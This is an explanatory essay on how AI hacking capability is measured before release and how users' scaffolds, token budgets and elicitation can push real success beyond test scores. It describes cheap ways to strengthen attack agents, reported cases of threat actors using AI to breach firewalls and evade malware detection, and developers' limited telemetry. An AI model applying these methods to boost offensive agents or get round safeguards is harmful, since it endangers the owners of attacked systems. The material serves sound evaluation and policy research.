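# Measuring AI hacking capability in real use, as users' agent setups outgrow pre-release tests

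## How AI hacking ability is tested, and what users change afterwards

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in. Their developers and a few government institutes measure this ability before a new model is released. The results affect who gets access to the model and under what restrictions. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is the top level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI based this conclusion on a few days of internal test results and on expert assessments.

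A model's test score also depends on the instructions it is given, the tools it can use and how long it may work. Testers choose these before release, but users make their own choices for as long as the model stays on the market, and some users have more time, more money or better ideas than the testers had.

### From chatbot to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. Suppose the administrator of a small office's network wants to know which of its computers run outdated software. If the administrator asks a chatbot, the model explains how to list the computers and suggests a command to try. The model has no direct access to the network, so the administrator runs the command, pastes the output back and asks what it means.

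The same model can also use a terminal, the window where an administrator types commands. A short program runs each command the model writes and feeds the output back to it as new text, repeating this until the model writes that the job is done. This loop turns the chatbot into an agent, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents.

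The administrator can also give the model a network scanner, a standard program that lists the machines on a network and the services each one offers, which saves a lot of trial and error. A notes file helps too, because a model can work with only a limited amount of text at once and by default keeps nothing between sessions. With notes, Tuesday's session can pick up at the eleventh machine instead of starting over. The administrator can also split the work among sub-agents, which are copies of the model. One copy divides the building into floors, others check a floor each, and another reviews the combined report for mistakes. With these additions, the same model gives the office a finished list instead of advice.

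The scaffold, which many engineers call the "harness", is everything around the model in this example, including the code, prompts, tools, memory and sub-agents. Engineers at Anthropic found that the scaffold's design substantially affects how well agents write software over long stretches. One of their designs, with a planner, a generator and an evaluator, built complete applications over several hours of autonomous work.

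Scaffolds also go out of date. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold, so the company's engineers added resets to the scaffold. Such a fix assumes a weakness that the next model may not have. The best scaffold for a new model has therefore probably not been written when testers first get access to the model.

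### What the tests ask, and what a pass means

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from receiving the instruction to stopping. Evaluators usually measure hacking ability with three kinds of task, and a successful run means something different in each.

Capture-the-flag tasks come from hacking competitions for people. The tester hides a string of characters, the flag, inside a system that has a weakness, and the agent passes if it retrieves the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an AISI study, uses 70 tasks, of which 18 suit someone with a technical background and little knowledge of security, and 8 require ten years or more of security experience. No model could complete the expert-level tasks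 before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A pass shows that the agent can find and use one weakness in a small system that the tester knows has one. AISI notes that even the expert tasks test specific skills in isolation.

Exploit-writing tasks start after someone has found a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a program. The tester gives the agent the flaw and asks for an exploit, which is code or input that lets an attacker use the flaw, for example to run commands on the machine. ExploitBench, a benchmark that appears in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), works this way. So does the larger *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which contains 898 real vulnerabilities from ordinary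 programs, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and the Linux kernel. *ExploitGym* gives the agent the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default withholds the patch that later fixed the flaw.

To pass a task in ExploitGym, an agent must capture a flag that only code with unauthorised privileges can reach. A second AI agent then reads the record of the run to check that the exploit used the intended flaw, because the first agent might have used an easier one or copied a published attack. A pass shows that the agent can exploit a flaw somebody else found, but not whether it could have found the flaw itself. A pass also isn't evidence of bad intent, because defenders write exploits too, to judge how serious a flaw is and which patch to install first.

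Wang and colleagues report results for each pair of model and scaffold. In May 2026 the best pair was Mythos Preview in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 157 working exploits, or about 17% of the set. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex CLI was second with 120. Each run had two hours, and the target programs' standard defences were switched off. Turning the defences on cut the success rates substantially, though not to zero.

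Cyber ranges are simulated networks, and they are the closest tests to a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines, and a full solution takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the entire network. Testers can give partial credit by counting the steps completed. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt. An agent that passes a range can chain many different actions together and recover when one fails, without human help.

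How well such a pass predicts success on real networks depends on how the range was built, and The Last Ones was an easy target. It had weaknesses planted for the agent to find, nobody defended it, and the agent wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range that AISI has built since, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution. This is much stronger evidence of ability to attack real networks than a pass on The Last Ones, even though a misconfiguration gave the models extra access at the start and there were still no human defenders.

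Some evaluators now test models on real targets as well as simulated ones. The evaluation company Irregular runs single-skill challenges, full attack scenarios, and a suite in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in that suite and none of the "Elite" ones.

Both the ExploitGym experiments and the Zero Energy runs were done with safeguards off. Safeguards limit what a released model will do for its users: trained refusals, classifiers (programs that screen requests and replies for signs of misuse), account bans, and rules about who may have access. Testers disable them to find out what the model can do without them. A member of the public with the same model and scaffold would presumably get less far, at least until they found a way around the safeguards.

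### Token budget, time horizon and elicitation

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token budget caps how many a run may use. Once the budget is used up, the run stops and the tester records a failure, whether the agent was stuck or one command away from the flag. An agent can use its budget on one long attempt, which leaves room to notice and fix mistakes, or on several short ones, only one of which has to succeed.

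A tight token cap limits agents most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. AISI has often capped its narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens and its ranges at 100 million, and scores were still rising at the higher cap. An ordinary user could afford that many tokens, since a 100-million-token range run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85 by AISI's figures.

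The time horizon summarizes a model's passes and failures as a length of time. Testers label each task with the time a human expert would need, record how often the model succeeds, and fit a curve that shows success falling as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite.

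Those 16 minutes measure the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model runs, which may be much shorter or longer. The human times are also less certain than they look. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. For The Last Ones, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives 14 hours of expert work for the whole attack, while the institute's later posts give about 20.

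Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a trained model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes techniques such as prompting the model to break a problem into parts, giving it tools, choosing the best of several answers, using agent scaffolds, and having copies of the model criticise one another. Further training can serve the same purpose. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. It also notes that malicious users differ widely in their skill at elicitation and in the computing power they can pay for.

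To keep scores comparable between models, AISI deliberately measures time horizons with a simple scaffold and a low cap of 2.5 million tokens, rather than trying to get the most out of each model. If it changed the scaffold and token cap with each new model, it could no longer tell whether a higher score came from the model or from the setup. AISI acknowledges that this approach understates what the models can do, so the scores may be a poor guide to what a determined user will achieve.

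### What a developer can see after release

Once a model is released, its developer collects telemetry, which records the tools that deployed agents call, how long they work, what errors they hit and sometimes how the job turned out. How much the developer sees depends on whose scaffold the user chooses.

Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the company can link requests into sessions and follow a piece of work from start to finish. In one recent analysis, Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. Many customers instead use the API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. Anthropic cannot reliably group API requests into sessions, so it had to analyze 998,481 tool calls individually in its study of API traffic.

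If the office administrator had worked in Claude Code, Anthropic could in principle follow the plan, the scan and the final report as one session. With a home-made scaffold on the API, Anthropic would receive one request containing some scan output, then another from a sub-agent covering the second floor. Each request includes some context, such as the conversation so far, but nothing reliably marks the two as parts of one job, and the developer may never learn whether the list was correct. This limits what developers can learn about the scaffolds most likely to outperform the testers', which are ones that users build themselves. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on private machines, the developer may see nothing and cannot ban anyone. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

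Even a complete record can be misread, because many people have lawful reasons to make an agent attack something. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. Bug hunters look for flaws in other firms' software, often for a reward from the vendor. Students practise on capture-the-flag exercises, and evaluators run the tests described above. Much of this activity looks like crime in network traffic. When Anthropic grouped its API tool calls by how risky they appeared, several of the highest-risk groups seemed to be security evaluations, and the company could not distinguish actions in a test from actions against a live system.

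### A fixed score and a moving scaffold

A pre-release score measures one version of a model in one scaffold, tested over a few days or weeks. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November 2026, using a version that predated the public release. Scores can change even before users modify anything. When AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview, the model's result on The Last Ones rose from 3 solutions in 10 attempts to 6. After release, a model may stay the same for months while users write better prompts, add tools, pay for longer runs and copy each other's scaffolds, and nobody reruns the original test after each of these changes.

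Suppose that a year after launch, a developer counts ten times as many successful hacking runs per month as it did at the start. Better scaffolds could explain the rise, but so could ten times as many users or a shift towards easier targets, even if no user achieved anything the testers had not already seen. What record, in the developer's logs or elsewhere, would show that users have exceeded the pre-release test score?

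## What realized cyber capability is

Anyone who says that users have exceeded a pre-release score is comparing two success rates, and neither rate belongs to the model alone. The probability that a run succeeds can be written as

p(model, scaffold, operator, budget, target, safeguards).

The operator is the person running the agent, and the budget covers tokens, time and money. The target is the system under attack and what counts as success against it, such as reading one protected file or controlling the whole network. Changing any of the six can change p.

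A test fixes all six. For Mythos Preview's ExploitGym result, the scaffold was Claude Code, the budget was two hours per run, no human helped, and both the targets' defences and the model's safeguards were off. Under these settings, p averaged about 0.17 over the set. Evaluated capability is this number together with the settings. The settings belong in the definition because users' scaffolds can lower a score as well as raise it. In *DCAS* (2026), a study of coding agents, every model the researchers had fine-tuned did worse in at least one scaffold other than the one it was trained on.

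After release, users choose everything except the model. Even the safeguards differ from user to user, since some developers relax them for security professionals whom they have vetted. If user u attacks target t, the success probability is

p_u(t) = p(model, scaffold_u, operator_u, budget_u, t, safeguards_u).

Realized capability is the distribution of these probabilities across users and their targets. Users can also train open-weight models further, and it makes sense to count that training as part of their setup.

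Small changes can raise p substantially. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an open-weight model capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students. The basic agent solved 58% of them in a single attempt. The researchers then tried to improve the agent without outside help, using eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. The most effective method within that budget was letting the model rewrite its own instructions after each failed attempt, which raised success by more than 40% over the baseline. Training the model on just 33 of its own successful runs also improved its results on tasks it had not seen.

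### The average user and the best user

Realized capability can mean the average success rate across users or the highest rate that any user achieves. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a task on which the testers' agent succeeded 30% of the time. Of these, 990 have simple scaffolds and succeed 2% of the time, while ten have excellent scaffolds and succeed 60% of the time. The average success rate is 2.6%, far below the test score, but the best users succeed twice as often as the testers did.

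The average also depends on whether it is taken over users or over runs. If each of the ten skilled users makes 99 attempts and everyone else makes one, half of all runs come from the skilled users. The average success rate per run is then 31%, just above the test score, although no user's chance of success on a given run has changed.

The average result across users helps estimate how many intrusions will succeed out of a given number of attempts, or whether the model is worth its price to an ordinary security team. The best result shows what people can now do with the model at all, and developers' danger thresholds mostly concern this. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "critical" level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can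 plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. One capable group could be enough to cause such harm, however many other users fail.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly reports that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the few queries most likely to produce the unwanted behaviour. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), evaluators try to test a model with the scaffolds and computing power that other people are likely to use, but the framework warns that others may put significantly more effort into elicitation than Google puts into assessing risk.

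Some dangers come from less skilled users, however. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a model as a cyber risk if it significantly lowers the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact they can have. For barriers to entry, the relevant figure is the best success that people without security training achieve with the model, because an expert hacker's result is weak evidence of what they can do.

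The best user is the one with the highest chance of success, p, and a single success may not identify that user. Someone with a 1% chance will occasionally succeed, and more users mean more such successes. Showing that a user's p is high takes repeated successes, or one that would be very unlikely at the tested rate. Test reports also include both average success rates and counts of challenges solved at least once. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average in Irregular's full attack scenarios, and solved 20 of 22 single-skill challenges at least once. The second figure shows that the model can solve those challenges, but not how reliably.

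An AI agent can greatly raise testers' average score without raising the top score. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 40 penetration testers had eight hours each to attack identical copies of a network. Half of them could use an AI agent, and the researchers scored everyone's confirmed findings by severity. Testers with the agent averaged 66 points and those without it averaged 27, but the top score was 135 with the agent and 158 without AI. With only 20 people in each group, the top score depends heavily on who took part, so this is weak evidence that AI fails to help the best testers.

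### Latent capability, willingness, volume and harm

Latent capability is the highest success rate that any scaffold and budget could get from the model, without human help and with safeguards off, whether or not anyone has found that setup. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly defines a capability as latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if it requires further training. Nobody can try every scaffold, so results from tests and from users are only lower bounds on latent capability. The gap between what a model could do and what people currently have it do, sometimes called a deployment overhang, can shrink for years without any change to the model.

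*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. Refusing nine requests in ten does not make a model less skilled at the tenth. Refusals lower realized capability, because p includes safeguards, but they do not change latent capability.

The value of p doesn't depend on the user's intentions. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic report on banned accounts, describes a hypothetical inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. That user has demonstrated capability without meaning to attack anyone. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) likewise defines a cyber-capable model by the offensive tasks it can perform as an agent. The definition doesn't cover the model's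 intent, its deployment or any harm that follows.

More runs produce more successes without changing the success rate, p. If users make 10,000 runs in a month and 2% succeed, there are 200 successes. At 100,000 runs and the same rate, there are 2,000. That increase would matter a great deal to the victims, but it would not be a reason to revise the model's test score.

Harm depends on what the attacker breaks into and what happens afterwards. Capturing a flag in an exercise may take more skill than stealing a hospital's patient records, but it hurts nobody. Risk scores for attackers usually combine capability with other factors, so a rising score can be hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues add up an actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. The share of banned accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of a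 year. Users may have become more capable, but worse intentions or more valuable victims would also raise the score. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed, and that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

### Uplift as speed, scale and depth

Uplift is the difference between what an actor achieves with AI and without it. An expert who breaks into a certain kind of network 95% of the time, with or without an agent, has a very high p but no uplift. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, 13 of 20 testers with the agent got past the outer servers and obtained findings on machines inside the network, compared with 3 of 20 without it. The uplift on this task was therefore 50 percentage points. Researchers could not have measured that uplift from the AI users' telemetry alone.

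Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes uplift as the "capability boost" from AI, or how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. AI can boost an actor's capability without increasing the harm they cause, and it can increase speed, scale or depth without increasing the other two. Only some of what these measures cover is capability in the sense of p.

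Depth is the clearest case of realized capability, because an attacker who gets further into a network or completes a harder step has succeeded at a task they previously failed. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that ran automated research on a major security product. The group found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and confirmed them in its own lab. Finding such flaws is difficult but has a checkable result, and evaluators could set a similar task.

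Speed counts as capability when the attacker has limited time. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian espionage actor had agents check whether security products were detecting its malware and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. If the agents finish before defenders can respond, an intrusion that would have failed may succeed, so p goes up. But if an attacker steals the same files in an hour instead of a week, and nobody would have intervened during the week, the AI has saved labour without changing p.

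Scale mostly means the volume of work done. One criminal in Anthropic's report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys left in the code. Each search was easy, and the criminal benefited from doing so many. Work at high volume can cause more damage than a single brilliant exploit, so Anthropic has good reason to include scale when it assesses uplift. But scale is poor evidence that a model can do something its testers missed.

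### Four hard cases

From 11 January to 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking actor broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that the actor used at least two commercial AI services to plan the operation, write tools and run the attacks. The firewalls had management pages open to the internet and weak passwords with no second login step, and AWS saw no exploitation of any FortiGate vulnerability. These targets were far easier than the ones evaluators use, so realized capability did not rise above the tested level here. When the actor tried harder targets, patched software and closed ports repeatedly stopped the attack. AWS rates the operation as broad but shallow. The uplift from AI was probably still large, since AWS judges that a campaign of this size would once have needed a bigger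 and more skilled team.

Sometimes a conventional tool does the hard step and the model only starts it. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents in *Incalmo* on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, where success meant reaching at least one critical machine or set of data. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 3 networks when it had to write its own low-level commands, and in 37 when it used the researchers' Incalmo system. In that system, the model only chooses the next high-level task, such as scanning a network or taking over a machine, and specialised components built on experts' methods carry it out.

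Realized capability rose in this case, because the components are part of the scaffold and a user who has them can do things with Sonnet 4 that a user with a plain command line cannot. It is less clear how much the model contributed. Singer and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, also succeeded in most networks when it used Incalmo, so the choice of model mattered less than the scaffold. Some intelligent planning does seem necessary, because Caldera, an automated attack tool with over 1,000 built-in actions and no language model, made almost no progress in the ten networks where the researchers tried it. Caldera is an imperfect control, since its actions differ from Incalmo's components. A better control would keep the components and replace the model with a fixed script. If p stayed the same, as it would for a tool that needs only someone to start it, the model would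 have contributed nothing and there would be no AI capability to count. Similarly, Wei and colleagues excluded outside help from their experiments because it makes it harder to tell whether the model contributed to the risk.

The testers in the Yu experiment intervened 1,131 times in all, or about 57 times each. When one tester's agent reported that it had run out of ways to attack, the tester told it to keep looking, and it went on to get inside the network. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. In one run with no human help, the agent never gained a foothold on an internal machine.

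Realized capability rose for the expert and the agent together, but not for the agent alone. This success doesn't show that a novice could get the same result, and it wouldn't meet the part of OpenAI's threshold that rules out human intervention. It still matters to the victim, and a test without a skilled operator would have missed it. The result also depends on whether success is measured by points or by depth. The experts added a lot of depth but little to the score on average. The unaided agent scored 76 points, more than the average assisted tester, because it found many flaws in the outer servers.

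The number of interventions also doesn't show how much an expert contributed. Of the 1,131 interventions, only 40 corrected an error, while nearly half told the agent what to do next and 193 approved something it had proposed. Twenty messages saying "go ahead" are much weaker evidence of human skill than one message identifying the right machine to attack.

The last case is a model that could succeed but refuses. Singer and colleagues could not test OpenAI's o-series or GPT-5 models because safeguards in the public API stopped the models from carrying out attacks. For a user who cannot get past those safeguards, p is close to zero, so realized capability has not risen, however skilled the model is. If someone later finds a way around the safeguards, or gets permission to use the model with fewer of them, realized capability will rise at once, even if neither the model nor the scaffold improves.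 Similarly, Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026 isn't evidence that the models lack the ability. The safeguards may have worked, few attackers may have had access, or Anthropic may have failed to notice some misuse.

Safeguards also complicate comparisons between real use and tests. Google defines its critical capability levels by what a model could do without mitigations, and evaluators often switch safeguards off. Safeguards may therefore fully explain why users do worse than the test. But if users do better on the same task with safeguards on, the test's scaffold, budget or lack of a skilled operator must have held the model back, since safeguards rarely help an attacker.

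### Comparable tasks

The phrase "above the evaluated level" is meaningful only for comparable tasks. If testers record 30% success at writing exploits and users record 60% success at guessing weak passwords, we can't tell from those numbers whether users have surpassed the testers. The tasks have to match in the kind of work, the difficulty, the defences, the attacker's starting access and the definition of success. The scaffold, operator and budget may differ, because the comparison is meant to detect the effect of those differences.

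Siddik warns that scores from different cyber benchmarks are not directly comparable, because their tasks, scaffolds and success criteria differ. Real attacks can also differ from tests in where they start and whether the attacker can retry. AISI's ranges begin once the attacker has network access, so a criminal who starts outside the company must first gain that access. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program copied to the attacker's own computer, from those that remember earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. An agent that solves a resettable task once in ten attempts may get only one attempt at the login page.

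A real task doesn't have to match the test exactly to show that a user has exceeded the evaluated level, as long as the differences make the real task harder. Suppose a model takes over an undefended practice network in half of its test runs. If a user's agent takes over a similar but actively defended network half the time, with the same starting access and no human help, the user has exceeded the evaluated level even though the success rates are equal.

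## What a pre-release cyber score measures

How easily users can exceed a test score depends on the test conditions. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens per attempt and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. A user who pays for 50 million tokens per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time would far exceed a score published from the 2-million-token test, but would only match one from a 50-million-token test.

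Disabled safeguards, ready network access and a lack of defenders instead make a score too high as a forecast of real attacks. The same score can therefore be too low for a patient user attacking an easy target and too high for someone facing a security team.

### Success as a function of budget

Testers can learn a model's success rate at many budgets from one set of long runs. For each run, they record how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. The success rate at a budget of t tokens is then

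S(t) = (runs that succeeded within t tokens) / (all runs).

Suppose an agent makes ten runs, each capped at 50 million tokens. One succeeds within 2.5 million tokens, two more within 10 million, and another two before the cap. The other five fail. The score is 10% at 2.5 million tokens, 30% at 10 million and 50% at 50 million. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, treats ability in general as a curve of this kind, with money, time or tokens on the horizontal axis.

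AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied how much testing at a single token budget can miss. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they compared 12 models on seven benchmarks. Six of the models attempted five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge. For the two cyber benchmarks, the researchers reused earlier AISI data, in which ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens and five attempted The Last Ones with a cap of 100 million.

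Each model attempted each task five times in a deliberately simple scaffold. The scaffold gave the agent basic tools, replaced older text with a summary when the conversation grew too long, and allowed repeated submissions. In the cyber tests, the agent was told whether it had succeeded but got no hints about partial progress. McFadyen and colleagues present their results as a lower bound because they did not try to build the best scaffold for each benchmark.

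On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still gaining at 50 million tokens. The researchers' threshold for "still gaining" was low, at one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points for the last doubling. AISI's summary of the work gives a better idea of the size of the effect. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens. One recent model's 80% time horizon rose from around 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours at 50 million. For the strongest models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

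The budget matters this much because tasks that take people longer also need more tokens. AISI compared human time with token use on 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, using the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time, with a lot of variation between tasks. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

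Agents with large budgets must also have failed for reasons other than running out of tokens. If the tokens needed were proportional to human time, and the cap were the only obstacle, a budget 20 times as large would give a horizon 20 times as long, but AISI's horizons became only six or seven times as long. The 14-hour figure is particularly uncertain because, according to AISI's time-horizon post, the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours.

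Users with an ordinary scaffold can easily exceed a low-budget score by letting the agent work for longer. AISI's runs at the 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. On its two cyber ranges, AISI found that increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and that the operator needed no particular technical skill to benefit.

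AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points, so returns per token diminish as the budget grows. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so in the example of a rise from 5% to 30%, each doubling adds about 5 points. The next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens for models from every release period it examined.

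McFadyen and colleagues also found such limits on some benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens raised the score by only 0.3 percentage points. Extra tokens hardly improved scores on medical questions. AISI suggests that a larger budget helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it works. If so, a tight token cap understates hacking ability more than it understates medical knowledge.

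### Why AISI keeps a low cap

The simple scaffold and 2.5-million-token cap in AISI's time-horizon series keep models comparable and also make it possible to calculate a horizon. To estimate an 80% horizon, testers need tasks long enough that the model fails fairly often. If it almost never fails, they can't tell whether its horizon is 12 hours or 100. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the cap, and all six without it. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the cap.

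In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above the trend.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the token cap. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large budget. A horizon that appears to double every four months under the low cap would double every two and a half months at the steeper rate. The gap between a low-cap score and what users can get by paying for longer runs has therefore been growing, even without better scaffolds.

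### Cheap ways to improve an agent

Users can change much more than the token cap. In May 2025, Wei and colleagues described five ways an attacker could improve an agent without outside help. The attacker can give it more attempts, allow more steps per attempt, or have the model revise its instructions after each failure. The attacker can also train the model on its own successful runs, or have it redesign its workflow (the order in which it plans, uses tools and checks results). Training and workflow redesign happen before the attack and require practice tasks.

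Developers' tests at the time covered few of these options. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, Anthropic allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30 attempts per task and OpenAI allowed o3 and o4-mini 12, but neither company used the other four methods.

Extra attempts can make a large difference. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

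1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success. Scores across a set of tasks rise more slowly than applying this formula to the average p would give, because an agent may solve some tasks almost every time and others never. Wei and colleagues found that extra attempts and extra steps both helped, with diminishing returns. With more steps, the agent often got stuck repeating the same command. Revising the instructions was the most effective method, and it let the model take account of what had already failed.

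The gain of more than 40% over the original agent's 58% success rate comes from comparing a single attempt by the original agent with the chance that at least one of several attempts by the improved agent succeeds. This comparison is fair only for targets that the attacker can reset. If a target allows only one attempt, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which Wei and colleagues found usually takes more computing power.

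The experiment also used an old model for this field, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder from 2024. The best models of late 2026 would probably solve most of the high-school tasks on the first attempt, leaving little room for improvement. So it would be a mistake to multiply a current test score by 1.4 to estimate what users can achieve. It is more likely to remain true that a few dollars of computing can improve an agent even if its builder adds no expertise. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least keep increasing the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

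### Easier targets than real networks

AISI concluded from its April 2026 tests that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

Results also varied between ranges. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure is little evidence of how well it could attack the industrial equipment. The later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

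Ten attempts also leave a wide margin of error. Three successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate, so a user who succeeds half the time on a similar cyber range hasn't clearly exceeded that score.

AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, is closer to a real company network. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and worked with the security firm SpecterOps. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to Constantin, GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not previously seen in its ranges.

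AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance in public deployment, where safeguards are on. The setup error that gave the models extra access at the start also makes it harder to tell how often they would have succeeded from the intended starting point. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, its failures suggest that this access wasn't enough to make the range easy. Correcting the error and repeating the runs would be the most direct way to find out how much the extra access helped.

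The absence of defenders may be the more important limitation. In Irregular's single-skill challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At evading detection, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. A model has little reason to stay hidden on a range without defenders, so GPT-6 Astra could succeed on Zero Energy where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, despite being hardly any better at evasion.

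AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the "critical" cyber threshold. This is reasonable for the part of the threshold about carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal, because the models found their own route through a network with strong security controls. But Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. "Hardened" evidently covers a wide range of defences, and success on Zero Energy doesn't show how the models would do against the strongest.

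### The ceiling effect

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs, so even a much better scaffold could not raise its success rate on this range. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. It means that success rates on Zero Energy can't show whether users with better scaffolds get more out of the model than testers did.

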